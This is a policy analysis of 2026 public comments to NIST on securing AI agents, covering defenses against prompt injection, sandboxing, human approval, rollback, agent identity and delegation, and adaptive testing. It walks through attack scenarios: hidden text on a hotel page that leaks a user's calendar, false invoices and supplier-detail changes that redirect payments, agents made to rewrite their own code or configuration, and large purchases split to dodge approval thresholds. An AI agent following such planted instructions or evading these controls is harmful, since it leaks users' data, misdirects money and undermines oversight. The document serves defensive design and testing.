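The objection is still fair. If an agent under test at an AI company broke into a hospital's scheduling system, the hospital might not know that an agent did it, or whose agent, and most of the evidence would be on the developer's computers. Nearly all of the ten practices are instructions for the developer.

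The guidance partly addresses this by recommending that developers coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. The hospital can also follow SP 800-61, since for the hospital this is an ordinary break-in. But a victim can use a reporting channel only if it knows which developer to contact, and it can't insist that the developer follow any of these practices, because they are voluntary.

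NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November 2, lists an update of SP 800-61 among the areas for future work. It also mentions clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users, but the hospital is none of these. Compensation is up to the courts and Congress, and a developer could follow all ten practices, call the hospital within the hour and still deny that it owes the hospital anything. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) argues that liability law still has essential gaps, especially for model developers.

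## Comments of March 2026: which protections to rely on

The damage an agent does depends on what it can reach, whether somebody hijacked it or it misread a request. Anthropic divided the protections into four layers: the model, the tools it can call, the scaffold software (which Anthropic calls the harness) and the execution environment, meaning the machine, files and network connections the agent runs with. It told NIST that most security testing concentrates on the model, although the scaffold and the environment determine what happens once the model fails. A model that obeys a hidden instruction may only waste time in a closed sandbox, but it could seriously harm a user if it has access to her whole disk and stored passwords.

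Commenters mostly agreed that no single layer of protection is enough. They differed on how much to rely on the model's own resistance to attacks and how much on deterministic enforcement. Deterministic enforcement uses fixed rules in ordinary software, outside the model, to allow or block an action whatever the model outputs. For example, a rule might let an agent pay only suppliers already in the company's ledger.

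### The model

Li and colleagues explained why the instruction hierarchy, the ranking that developers train models to follow, often fails. Models give extra weight to recent text, and the text with the least authority tends to come last. Training for helpfulness also makes them tend to comply with the latest request. Newer models generally follow the ranking better, but most tests use conflicts that hardly matter for security, such as whether to answer in capital letters, so the improvement may not carry over to attacks.

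Companies can also put a filter in front of the model, often a smaller model that flags text resembling an attack. Because nearly everything an agent reads is harmless, false alarms can far outnumber detected attacks. Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 documents a day, ten of which contain an attack, and the filter catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It will flag nine attacks and about 1,000 harmless documents, so fewer than 1% of the flagged documents will contain an attack. If the company discards everything the filter flags, its agents lose about 1,000 useful documents a day. Filters also take time, and an agent that reads fifty pages for one task has to wait for the filter fifty times.

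Li and colleagues judged that both methods are still active research subjects with some early use in products, and that neither is reliable alone.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

Wallsten and Oh Lam write that two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited attacks that got past such defenses more than 90% of the time. The figure comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions.

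"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps revising the text to get around each defense. Its automated attackers had plenty of computing power and repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and kept what worked. The paper also used an online contest with more than 500 participants.

| Type of defense | How it works | Defenses tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
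|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks or repeats the trusted text, or adds a protective instruction | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | A separate model flags suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
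| Hidden checks | Runs a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed every time; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

Most of these defenses had stopped nearly all attacks in their developers' own tests. MetaSecAlign, for instance, let through 2% of the stock attacks in AgentDojo, the environment CAISI used in January 2025, but 96% of the adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues also compared people with the automated search on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the people, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

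The 90% figure doesn't measure how often attacks succeed against agents in use. Two of the 12 defenses were meant to stop chatbots from giving users harmful answers, and the test of StruQ only required the model to print a set phrase. When attacking the filters, the researchers let their attacker see the filter's confidence score, which criminals usually can't see. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

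All 12 defenses tested in the paper depend on how a model responds to text. The paper is therefore strong evidence against relying on the model and its filters alone, but it did not test the alternative that many commenters preferred, which is fixed rules about which actions an agent may take.

### The tools

An agent can do only what its tools allow, so Anthropic thought least privilege applied most directly to tools. A company can withhold a tool or limit what it can do. An agent that reads email may need only some of it, and one that makes payments may not need to pay strangers.

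Ordinary code can enforce these limits before a tool runs. Li and colleagues described lists of permitted and forbidden tools, caps on how often an agent may delete files or move money, and checks that a tool's inputs have the expected form. If the invoice agent could pay only into accounts recorded in the ledger, and couldn't change the bank details there, the false details an attacker planted in its memory wouldn't redirect its payments.

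Such narrow limits suit an agent with one job. People want a general assistant for tasks they haven't thought of yet, and Anthropic conceded that such an assistant needs broad access, which makes the other layers of protection more important. Anthropic also found that agent protocols support narrow permissions unevenly. Li and colleagues added that very detailed permissions are hard to write, check and maintain. They suggested starting with roles, as companies do for employees, and adding a limit on the total risk an agent may take.

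The March 2026 comments called tool lists and human confirmation the most mature protections because so many products already use them. But wide use doesn't show that a control is mature, since a badly built one can be widely used too.

### The scaffold software

Every tool call passes through the scaffold, so Anthropic saw it as the natural place to record and check what an agent does. A scaffold can also keep untrusted text away from decisions. Li and colleagues described CaMeL, a 2025 research design with two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads the emails and web pages but can't call tools. The scaffold runs the program and tracks which values came from outside, so it can keep them from influencing sensitive actions.

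For the invoice, the plan might be to find the supplier's latest message, extract the amount and enter it in the ledger. Hidden text telling the agent to forward the mailbox can't add a step to this plan, but other hidden text could still make the reading model return a false amount.

CaMeL's main limitation is that the plan must be written before the agent reads anything. This fails when a user asks the agent to handle whatever customers request in today's mail, because the plan depends on what the mail says. Li and colleagues regard this as an open problem for general assistants.

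Fixed rules also need protection from the agent itself, because a hijacker can have the agent rewrite any rule it is able to change. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-source assistants two months after the comment period: OpenClaw, the minimal Nanobot, the security-focused IronClaw, and NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw in a sandbox. All four control access to files with the same privileges they use to process strangers' messages. By sending messages, an attacker could get OpenClaw to overwrite its own program code and could change the configuration of both OpenClaw and IronClaw.

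### The execution environment

Anthropic wanted the hardest limits placed in the agent's environment, because limits there hold even if every protection above them fails. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that commenters most often recommended combining least privilege, isolation and controls on the running agent.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for virtual machines over containers because containers share the host's kernel, the core part of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A container gives a program its own view of the files and the network, but if an agent runs malicious code that exploits a flaw in the shared kernel, the code can escape and may reach everything on the machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. An attacker who breaks that kernel must still break the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual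 machines, which usually offers much less to attack.

Virtual machines generally need more memory and start more slowly, so they cost more for a company that runs thousands of short tasks. The extra cost seems worth paying for coding agents, because they routinely run code that nobody has reviewed. But neither kind of isolation protects the customer database if the company gives the agent a password to it.

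The tests by Pirch and colleagues support relying on isolation, if it is thorough. They tried five attacks that a sandbox ought to stop, such as stealing stored credentials. All five worked against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. One worked against IronClaw, one against NemoClaw and none against Nanobot, whose optional sandbox the researchers turned on. But they tried each attack at most three times.

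Anthropic identified egress, the network traffic leaving the environment, as the choke point for stolen data. A company can allow connections only to listed addresses, so that an agent holding a secret can't send it to an unlisted server. Of the four assistants, only NemoClaw stopped the agent from fetching arbitrary web addresses. Yet all four could be made to send unauthorized messages to outsiders, probably because the messages went through a chat service the agent was supposed to use, and an address list can't block individual recipients on that service.

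### The hotel page, layer by layer

In Perplexity's calendar attack, the user asks only for a comparison of hotels, so each layer offers a chance to stop the theft.

| Layer | Protection | Where the attack stops | How it could still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training and filters | The model ignores the hidden text | The attacker finds a wording that works |
| Tools | No calendar access during hotel searches | The calendar lookup fails | The task needs the calendar |
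| Scaffold software | The plan is fixed before the agent opens the page | The lookup isn't in the plan | The task is too open-ended to plan |
| Execution environment | Connections only to listed sites | The agent has the entries but can't reach the attacker's server | The entries leave through a listed site |

Now suppose the user asks the agent to book a hotel on nights when she is free. The agent needs her calendar, and the booking site has to be on the list of permitted sites. One listing contains a hidden instruction for guests to describe their week in the "special requests" box. If the model follows it, the agent books a room and types her appointments into the box, where the hotel's owner can read them. The agent has used only permitted tools, followed a reasonable plan and contacted only a permitted site.

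### What fixed rules cannot judge

Ordinary email raises the same difficulty. Suppose a purchasing agent may write to approved suppliers, and when one asks about price, the agent replies that the company would pay up to $80,000. Software using fixed rules can check the recipient, length and attachments, and can search for patterns such as credit card numbers. But only a person or system that understands the message can recognize that this sentence gives away the company's negotiating position, or that the same sentence would be fine in an email to the company's own lawyer.

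This is the best argument for keeping a model among the defenses, and several commenters allowed for one. Wallsten and Oh Lam listed Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, the software company Elastic and CrowdStrike as arguing for at least one deterministic layer outside the model. That is accurate for Perplexity, since Li and colleagues called such a layer necessary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) was milder. It called prompt injection unsolved and recommended "combining deterministic controls with dynamic, reasoning-based defenses". TechNet (2026), an association of technology executives, used almost the same words. The two groups probably share members, so their agreement may count for less than two independent opinions.

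TechNet argued that fixed safeguards provide predictable limits, while adaptive ones can detect threats that nobody wrote a rule for. But a model that checks another model's emails can be fooled by the same tricks, as the filters were in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. For cases that a company's rules can't settle, an unreliable check is still better than none, as long as the company doesn't let it decide alone where a mistake would be disastrous.

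None of these commenters proposed relying on the model alone. Anthropic wrote that no model will ever be perfectly robust and that designs which need perfect behavior "will eventually fail", an admission that carries some weight because Anthropic sells models. Li and colleagues wanted to keep the weaker defenses. Filters reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, training makes the rest less likely to succeed, and fixed rules limit the damage from those that do.

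The remaining dispute is mostly about how much usefulness to give up. A ban on calendar access would have stopped the first hotel attack, but it would also have prevented the agent from finding a room on a free night. Anthropic wanted each company to set the boundary according to what its agent can reach, and Anthropic's own products have different boundaries. Li and colleagues wanted a hard boundary in every system. Neither estimated how many legitimate tasks strict rules would block, so it is hard to say how strict is too strict. The evidence favors fixed rules for payments, deletions and other actions where a company can state the limit exactly.

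### Undoing what an agent did

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Elastic proposed software that learns an agent's normal behavior, isolates the agent when it acts suspiciously and rolls back its actions before the harm spreads. TechNet was more cautious and listed safe rollback among the subjects for research, along with circuit breakers, which halt a system when something goes wrong.

Rollback works well inside a virtual machine, where the software can save a snapshot of the whole machine and later restore it exactly. Pirch and colleagues restored the machine this way before every attack, so that nothing left over from one test could affect the next. Rollback is much less complete outside the machine. Restoring yesterday's copy of a live database removes the agent's mistakes, but also every order customers have placed since. An agent can often cancel a hotel booking, perhaps for a fee. In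 the hotel attack, restoring the user's machine would not remove her calendar from the attacker's server.

Recovery can also cause errors. Li and colleagues warned that it may repeat actions or apply old results to a system that has since changed. Suppose a company takes a snapshot at 9:00, the agent pays an invoice at 9:10, and the company restores the snapshot at 9:30. The agent's records now show the invoice as unpaid, so it pays again. To prevent this, the company has to keep a record of payments outside the snapshot and make the agent check it.

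Protections against irreversible actions have to work before the agent acts. Anthropic wanted agents to warn the user before deleting files in bulk, dropping a live database or writing to a large mailing list, even if the user's instructions could be read as permission. Developers can train the model to do this, add a classifier to the product, or label the tool. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's description mark it as destructive. Anthropic considered none of these protections fully reliable. A model may lack the information to distinguish a table of test data from the company's only customer list before deleting it, and the operator of a malicious tool has no reason to label it honestly.

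### When to ask a person

The simplest form of human oversight is for the scaffold to ask the user for approval before each action. This works for short tasks. But if an agent takes 300 actions and each approval takes ten seconds, the user would spend 50 minutes approving them, time in which she could do some of the work herself. Long before the end, she will probably be clicking "yes" without reading. Anthropic calls this consent fatigue, and Li and colleagues gave the same warning.

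Even a careful user may approve an attack one step at a time. TechNet pointed out that many of the most harmful behaviors consist of steps that each look harmless. Requests to check the calendar or open another web page seem sensible while an agent is looking for hotels.

Anthropic reported that experienced users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often. It concluded that they still oversee the agent, but at a different point. That is plausible, but the numbers could also mean that users grew tired of the prompts, began approving actions automatically, and then had more mistakes to interrupt. The numbers also don't measure how often an interruption came in time to prevent harm. CRA (2026), an association of computing researchers, warned that when agents take fast, high-stakes actions without immediate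 approval, people have little time to stop a malicious one.

Users can also review a plan before the agent acts. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent reads the code, asks questions and presents a plan, and it changes no files until the user has seen the plan. The user makes one considered decision about the whole approach instead of hundreds of hurried ones. Anthropic admitted that this works only if plans are short enough to read, and it did not want to abandon approval of individual actions. An attack can also begin after the review, when the agent opens a page containing malicious instructions. Reviewing a harmless plan such as "Compare five hotels" therefore protects the user only if the scaffold then blocks steps that the plan didn't include.

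Requiring approval only for high-stakes actions lets users focus their attention on those decisions. Docusign, which sells software for signing and managing contracts, gave the example of a $1 million renewal that goes through without a checkpoint. ServiceNow, Intuit and Okta also wanted human review to depend on the consequences, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. A company could let its agent renew a $200 subscription on its own but require a manager's signature above $10,000. The manager would then see a few requests a week and could read the contract each time.

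This is easy for purchases because software can compare two numbers. An agent could still split a $1 million purchase into 101 orders of about $9,900, so the company also needs a limit on the total. The stakes of an email or a change to a program are harder to measure. Li and colleagues suggested that users set a risk tolerance and that the agent ask them only when it estimates that the risk exceeds that level. But if the model makes the estimate, an attacker who has hijacked the model may be able to lower the estimate too.

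| Method | What the person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Whether to allow one tool call | Fatigue; harmful sequences of harmless steps |
| A plan | Whether the overall approach is right | Events after the review; long plans |
| High stakes | Whether to allow a few serious actions | Misjudged stakes; large actions split into small ones |

The model can also decide when to ask. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest. These questions also increased faster with task complexity than interruptions by users did. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude has at least some sense of its own uncertainty.

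The figure measures only how often Claude asked. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude may not have asked at the right moments and that the product's design also affects the rate. The data come from one company's users. Asking also helps only when the model is in doubt. An agent that confidently misreads a request to delete emails, or mistakes an attacker's text for part of its task, has no reason to ask, so this method suits ambiguous requests better than attacks.

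### Patching and updating

NIST had also asked how to patch agents. Patching the ordinary software in an agent is familiar work, though there can be a lot of it. Pirch and colleagues report that by May 2026, OpenClaw had accumulated more than 100 entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities in about six months, including five of critical and 41 of high severity. Users are protected only once they install the corrected versions.

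Replacing the model is riskier, because a new one may respond differently to the same instructions, and a filter or prompt that worked with the old model may fail. TechNet recommended regression testing (rerunning the tests for known weaknesses) as part of continuous evaluation whenever models, tools or prompts change. Fixed rules are less affected, since a list of permitted addresses works the same with any model. But a more capable model may find a route through the permitted addresses that the old model never tried, so the company should retest those limits too.

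## Agent identity and delegated permission

Fixed limits on an agent's actions work only if the system enforcing them knows which agent is calling and for whom. Suppose a user asks her assistant, agent A, to pay a plumber $400 by Friday. Agent A can read her mail but can't make payments, so it passes the job to agent B, a payment agent that another company runs. Agent B then calls her bank. Before it moves any money, the bank needs to know:

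- who asked (the user, who owns the account)
- which agent is acting (agent B, at agent A's request)
- what the user permitted (one payment of $400 to this plumber)
- until when (Friday)

Agent B could simply assert all of this, so the bank also needs proof.

### Passwords and long-lived keys

The easiest method is for the user to give agent A her banking password, which agent A passes to agent B. The plumber gets paid, but the bank sees only a login by the user. Agent B can now do anything she can, including emptying the account. If she stops trusting agent B, she has to change her password, which also cuts off agent A.

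The OpenID Foundation called this kind of sharing the most pressing security threat to agents today. Its members reported that private equity firms let AI assistants log in as partners to examine possible acquisitions, and that agents at insurance companies decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If an attacker hijacks one of these agents, the logs will show the partner or adjuster doing the damage. The reports are secondhand and name no companies, so they don't show how common the practice is. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures suggesting that agents commonly have no identity of their own. Only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

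An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to a service. It keeps the user's password private, but anyone who copies the key can use it, and it usually gives access to the whole service. NIST warned in an August 2026 blog post, *Back to the Future*, that companies often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Temporary credentials help only if they expire quickly. Members of the OpenID Foundation had seen companies store agent credentials that lasted four months. The foundation wanted most credentials to expire within minutes, since a thief could use a stolen one until it expired. The foundation also pointed out that most AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys for direct access to their models, so even careful companies had to keep some of these keys.

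### How existing tools would help

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to somebody's account. People encounter it when a website offers to import their contacts and sends them to Google or Microsoft to agree. If agent A could make the payment itself, OAuth would work like this:

1. Agent A sends the user to the bank's own login page, so the agent never sees her password.
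2. The bank shows her what agent A wants to do, and she agrees.
3. The bank gives agent A an access token, a string that represents this permission. The token covers only certain actions, called its scope, and expires after a short time.
4. Agent A sends the token with its payment request. The bank checks that the token is genuine, is still valid and covers the payment, then pays.

Scopes are often as broad as "make payments". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the bank write the amount and the plumber's account into the permission, so an attacker who hijacks agent A can't use the token to pay anyone else. Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it. With another extension, DPoP, the agent also signs each request with a secret key that it never sends, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

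The bank must also check that the caller is the agent it claims to be. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, can help. When a program at company B requests an identity, a trusted service there checks details such as the machine it runs on and the account it runs under. If these match the company's records, the service issues a short-lived digital certificate and renews it automatically. Agent B can then prove its identity without a stored password.

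Sometimes a permission has to end early, for example if agent B starts behaving strangely. The OpenID Foundation wanted a "kill switch" that immediately withdraws one agent's identity without disabling the user's account or her other agents. The bank would then have to check every request against a live record of withdrawn tokens, which takes time and fails if the record is unavailable. Waiting for the token to expire is simpler, but an agent that makes one payment a second can make 300 payments before a five-minute token expires.

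The foundation also warned about agents that finish their task but keep their permissions. SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across many systems, could help a company delete such an agent's accounts everywhere at once. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry guide from March, similarly recommended a short-lived identity for each agent, fresh checks before critical operations, and the ability to revoke access.

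### Handing the job to another agent

These tools work best when one user authorizes one program. In the plumber example, agent A must hand the job to agent B. If agent A forwards its own token, the bank either attributes the request to agent A or, if the token requires agent A's secret key, rejects it. If agent B uses only its own identity, the bank has no proof that the user asked for anything. The OpenID Foundation described a longer chain in which the last service may see only that "Agent D" is making a request. Otsuka and colleagues also judged that OAuth handles a single handover well but not a chain of them.

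One solution is for agent A to exchange its token at the bank for a new one made out to agent B. The new token identifies the user and both agents, permits no more than the old one, and might last ten minutes.

| What the bank receives | Who asked | Which agent acts | What it may do | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's password | Apparently the user | Hidden | Anything she can do | She changes the password |
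| A long-lived key | The key's owner | Unknown, since anyone may hold it | Usually anything the service offers | Somebody withdraws the key |
| Agent A's token, forwarded | The user | Apparently agent A | Pay the plumber $400 | The token expires |
| A token exchanged for agent B | The user | Agent B, for agent A | Pay the plumber $400 | Ten minutes later |

OAuth has had an extension for exchanging tokens since 2020. It can record the earlier agents in a chain, but for information only, and the recipient must not use that record to decide access. Engineers are developing another standard, transaction tokens, to carry the user's original permission through the whole chain. The OpenID Foundation noted in March that few systems used it yet.

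Attenuation means passing on only part of one's permission. For example, someone can lend a neighbor the garage key without giving them access to the house. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, lists attenuation among seven features of sharing that people rely on in the physical world but that online systems don't fully support.

Commenters disagreed about how firmly to require attenuation between agents. The OpenID Foundation wanted every handover to reduce the permission, so that no agent receives more authority than the sender of the request has. Anthropic called permissions between agents "a significant unsolved challenge". It asked what agent B should inherit from agent A, and whether agent B should pass agent A's credentials on to a third agent. It expected the answers to differ between systems, so it opposed a fixed rule here too.

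The foundation's rule is plainly right for the plumber's payment, but it is harder to apply when the second agent needs wider access than the first. Suppose an employee's assistant asks the personnel department's agent how many vacation days she has left. The personnel agent can read everyone's records, but for this request it should reveal only hers. If it reveals anyone else's, it becomes a confused deputy. The limit therefore has to apply to each request, and the personnel agent's own access can stay broad.

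The bank and company B may also have no relationship, so even if company B issues its agent a valid certificate, the bank has no reason to trust the issuer. The OpenID Foundation proposed a "trust fabric", in which a few recognized authorities vouch for the companies that issue identities and publish signed information about them. The bank could then check company B automatically, without a separate contract. The foundation cited the security system for cable modems, which covers hundreds of millions of devices, as evidence that this can work at scale. The precedent is encouraging for checking certificates, but a modem keeps its identity for years and runs approved software, while an agent may exist for ten minutes and choose its own steps.

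### Permission for actions nobody has listed

Somebody has to decide what a token permits before the agent uses it. This is easy for a single $400 payment. But if the user tells agent A to pay whatever bills arrive this month, nobody can list the recipients in advance, so the token must allow payments to recipients the user hasn't named, perhaps up to a monthly limit. An attacker who sends a convincing false invoice will then get a payment that passes every check, because the user, the agent and the token are all genuine.

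Software identities have a similar limit. Otsuka and colleagues point out that SPIFFE can prove that a trusted program is running but can't guarantee what it will do next. Two agents with the same model and code may behave differently because their developers gave them different standing instructions. The OpenID Foundation wanted an agent's identity to cover these instructions too, which would let the bank notice if company B rewrote them. The bank still couldn't check the emails and web pages the agent reads while working, where attackers hide their text.

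An agent can also serve several people at once. The foundation gave the example of an agent in a chat channel with twelve members who have different permissions. If the agent uses only the permissions that all twelve share, adding an intern to the channel could stop it from opening files that the other eleven need. If it uses every permission that any member has, the intern can read files meant only for managers. OAuth can't solve this problem because it is designed for a single owner granting access.

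The agent could ask a person whenever it needs a new permission. The OpenID Foundation mentioned a standard, CIBA, that lets a service request approval through a separate channel, such as the user's phone. Otsuka and colleagues objected that people can't keep up with agents this way. NIST compared the resulting consent fatigue to an attack in which criminals flood someone's phone with login requests until the person approves one to make them stop. NIST also warned that an agent able to ask its user questions might ask for her password, which would bring back the original problem.

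### NIST's identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example security systems from commercial products, took up agent identity separately from CAISI's request. On February 5, 2026, while CAISI was still collecting comments, the center published a concept paper and asked for comments by April 2 on whether and how it should demonstrate identity standards for agents.

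*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks how to identify an agent, whether its identity should last longer than its task, how to revoke its keys, and how to connect its actions to the person who authorized them. It also asks how least privilege can work when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. It raises the problem of data that becomes more sensitive when an agent combines it, and Anthropic gives the example of salaries deduced from files the agent is allowed to read. The standards it suggests trying include OAuth, SPIFFE, SCIM and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which itself relies on OAuth.

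The center limited its first effort to agents inside organizations, such as those that help staff with everyday tasks, analyze security data or develop software. A company usually controls its agents and the systems they use, so it can issue all the identities itself. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. This is a sensible place to start, but it leaves out the hardest part of the plumber example, because a bank could apply the results to its employees' agents but not to a call from agent B.

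The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference talk. NIST used them in its August post, which it published on August 27. NIST warned there against five habits:

- sharing a person's credentials with an agent
- giving agents long-lived keys
- granting broader access than the task needs
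- running agents under a user's own account on her computer
- relying too heavily on human approval

NIST wanted each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. It also wanted agents to use tokens that expire quickly, grant few permissions and work with only one service. Its statement that agents should be treated "like first-class entities" closely resembles what Okta, the identity management company, had told CAISI in March. The phrase is common in the industry, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Okta influenced NIST.

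The warning about local accounts matters most for coding agents. Many developers run an agent on their own laptop, where it inherits their access to files and company systems. The company then can't easily keep a central list of its agents or distinguish an agent's commands from the developer's. Because NIST expected people to keep working this way, it recommended a sandbox or a secured scaffold instead of a ban.

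NIST conceded that consumer agents are harder to manage. The bank doesn't control agent B's identity, and if the user has shared her password, the bank may not notice that an agent is making the request. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST said this work is at an early stage. NIST also argued that the secure method has to be the easy one, which seems right, because a user who can pay her plumber by pasting in a password won't read three consent screens.

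A reader replied under the post that permissions control an agent's reach "but not what the agent does with the permission". Better agent identification would not have stopped the payment of the false invoice. Afterward, though, the bank and the user could have established which agent paid and on whose instructions, and withdrawn only that agent's access.

In August, NIST promised a follow-up on the principles that lasting agent designs need. The follow-up, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, came out on October 27. It was another blog post, which carries less weight than a formal guideline. Galluzzo still described the demonstration as "planned" in the program for his November 10 talk. The demonstration is meant to produce a practice guide with detailed examples that companies can copy.

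Federal agencies need such a guide themselves. In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported that the government had no unified system for establishing AI agents' identities across agencies, according to official Doug Cossa.

### Recognizing agents on the open web

Unlike a bank, which knows its account holders, an online shop may get a visit from an unfamiliar agent acting for a customer it doesn't know. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, told CAISI that such sites need to distinguish human visitors, agents with a customer's permission, and malicious bots. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the coalition said current bot detection is designed mainly to block automation, so it can't recognize an agent sent by a customer. The coalition wanted standards that tie an agent to the person who authorized it without exposing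 that person's main credentials.

Okta, GoDaddy and Cloudflare also commented on CAISI's request, and each sells part of a possible solution. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, has developed a naming service that ties an agent to a domain, so others can look up who runs it. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, supports a method called Web Bot Auth. The agent's developer publishes a key, the agent signs each request with a matching secret key, and the site or Cloudflare checks the signature. The signature shows who operates the agent, but not whether a real customer sent it or whether an attacker has hijacked it.

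Anthropic agreed that developers should identify their agents and that each site's owner should decide how to treat them. It objected to intermediaries that block or charge identified agents by default, because this rewards developers for hiding what their agents are. For example, if a site blocks every agent that identifies itself but detects only half of those that don't, a developer can get an agent in only by hiding what it is. Anthropic added that foreign developers may be less open about their agents, so these defaults could put American companies at a disadvantage.

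The argument about incentives is sound, but Anthropic sells a browsing agent that becomes more valuable if websites admit it for free. Anthropic did not name any intermediary. Cloudflare is an obvious candidate, since in July 2025 it made blocking AI crawlers the default for new customers and began letting sites charge them. Crawlers differ from agents, though, because they collect pages for AI companies rather than visit on behalf of one user. Websites also choose to use Cloudflare, and many small ones couldn't identify agents by themselves. A site funded by advertising has good reason to turn away visitors that never look at ads. The default still matters, because many owners will never change it.

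Stricter identification could also divide the web. Otsuka and colleagues list a "two-tiered web" among the risks of the OpenID Foundation's approach to agents. Sites might admit agents from a few well-known companies and reject the rest, including harmless ones from developers too small to get verified.

### Whose design becomes the standard

Wallsten and Oh Lam worry that the design NIST chooses will become a barrier to firms with other designs. This risk is more serious for identity than for most other protections, because a company can choose its own sandbox without asking anyone, but an agent's credential is useless if the bank can't read it. If NIST's guide relied on domain names, for example, GoDaddy would gain customers, and a company with a different naming system might have to rebuild its product. Federal buyers and cautious banks might ask vendors to follow the guide even though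 it would be voluntary.

Not choosing a standard also has drawbacks. Otsuka and colleagues found that companies already sell identity products with incompatible credentials and different rules for delegation. If each of 50 agent companies had to make a separate arrangement with each of 200 banks, they would need 10,000 arrangements. With a shared standard, each of the 250 companies would have to implement it only once.

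Anthropic wanted industry-led bodies to write the standards, with government experts as observers or advisers. It cited MCP as its example, which other companies adopted within months of its release in late 2024. Such bodies can move faster than formal standards organizations, but a company whose own protocol becomes the starting point has an advantage over its competitors.

NIST could reduce the danger by specifying what a credential must prove (who asked, which agent is acting, what it may do and until when) and letting companies choose how to issue it. The OpenID Foundation allowed for alternatives when it called its own system, OpenID Federation, "one viable way" to build a trust fabric. Under this approach, banks would have to support several kinds of credential, which would cost them more but let a small company with a better design compete.

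## Comments of March 2026: testing and monitoring agents

A company that has given its agent a sandbox, fixed rules and its own credentials still has to check whether these protections work. Developers publish test scores for their models, but they choose the tools, data and attackers used in each test. The agent may behave differently in the company's setup, and a successful attack there may do far more damage.

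### What a model's score leaves out

Suppose two companies build invoice agents on the same model, and the model's developer reports that attackers hijacked it in 1% of attempts. One agent reads a single mailbox and drafts ledger entries for a clerk to check. The other reads everyone's mail and can pay any account. A successful attack on the first produces a bad draft, while the same attack on the second can cost the company its cash. The 1% may not hold for either agent, since both read documents and follow standing instructions that differ from those in the developer's test.

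For this reason, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, September 2026 draft) proposed that banks test each deployment of an agent. It defines a deployment by its model version, scaffold settings, tools, credentials, operating environment, accountable owner and date. The bank would then claim that the agent works reliably for a stated level of autonomy, area of business, kinds of action and set of controls.

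Testers can disprove each part of this claim. It fails if the bank says employees review every payment but the approval log shows them clicking "yes" by reflex, if the agent's credentials allow actions outside the list, or if a control described in the bank's documents is missing from the running system.

Test results can also become invalid when an agent gets a new model version, an extra tool or broader credentials, or when a control is weakened. For example, letting a tested agent send email could give it its first way to send data out, though a bank may see the change as a minor convenience.

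Testing every deployment is expensive. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform. They propose that such platforms use software to limit what any agent built there can do, and that testers then try to break that limit. This seems workable, though it tests only whether the limit holds, not whether the agents do good work. Three of the six authors are affiliated with MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks and so has an interest in more testing.

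### Attackers who adapt

Li and colleagues told CAISI that fixed sets of attacks can make a system look safer than it is, as CAISI's own hijacking experiments had shown. They wanted tests in realistic environments, with attackers who take several steps and adjust to the defenses in place.

An adaptive test of the invoice agent might go like this:

1. The tester hides an instruction to pay a new account. The scaffold blocks the payment because the account isn't in the company's ledger.
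2. The tester now knows about this rule and sends an email, apparently from a supplier, asking the agent to update the supplier's bank details. The agent does so, because keeping supplier records current is part of its job.
3. The next genuine invoice arrives. The agent pays the tester's account, which is now in the ledger.

The defense would have passed a test that used only the first attack. Li and colleagues also wanted benchmarks for the protections around the model, including attack filters, detection of malicious tools, and limits on what a hijacked agent can do.

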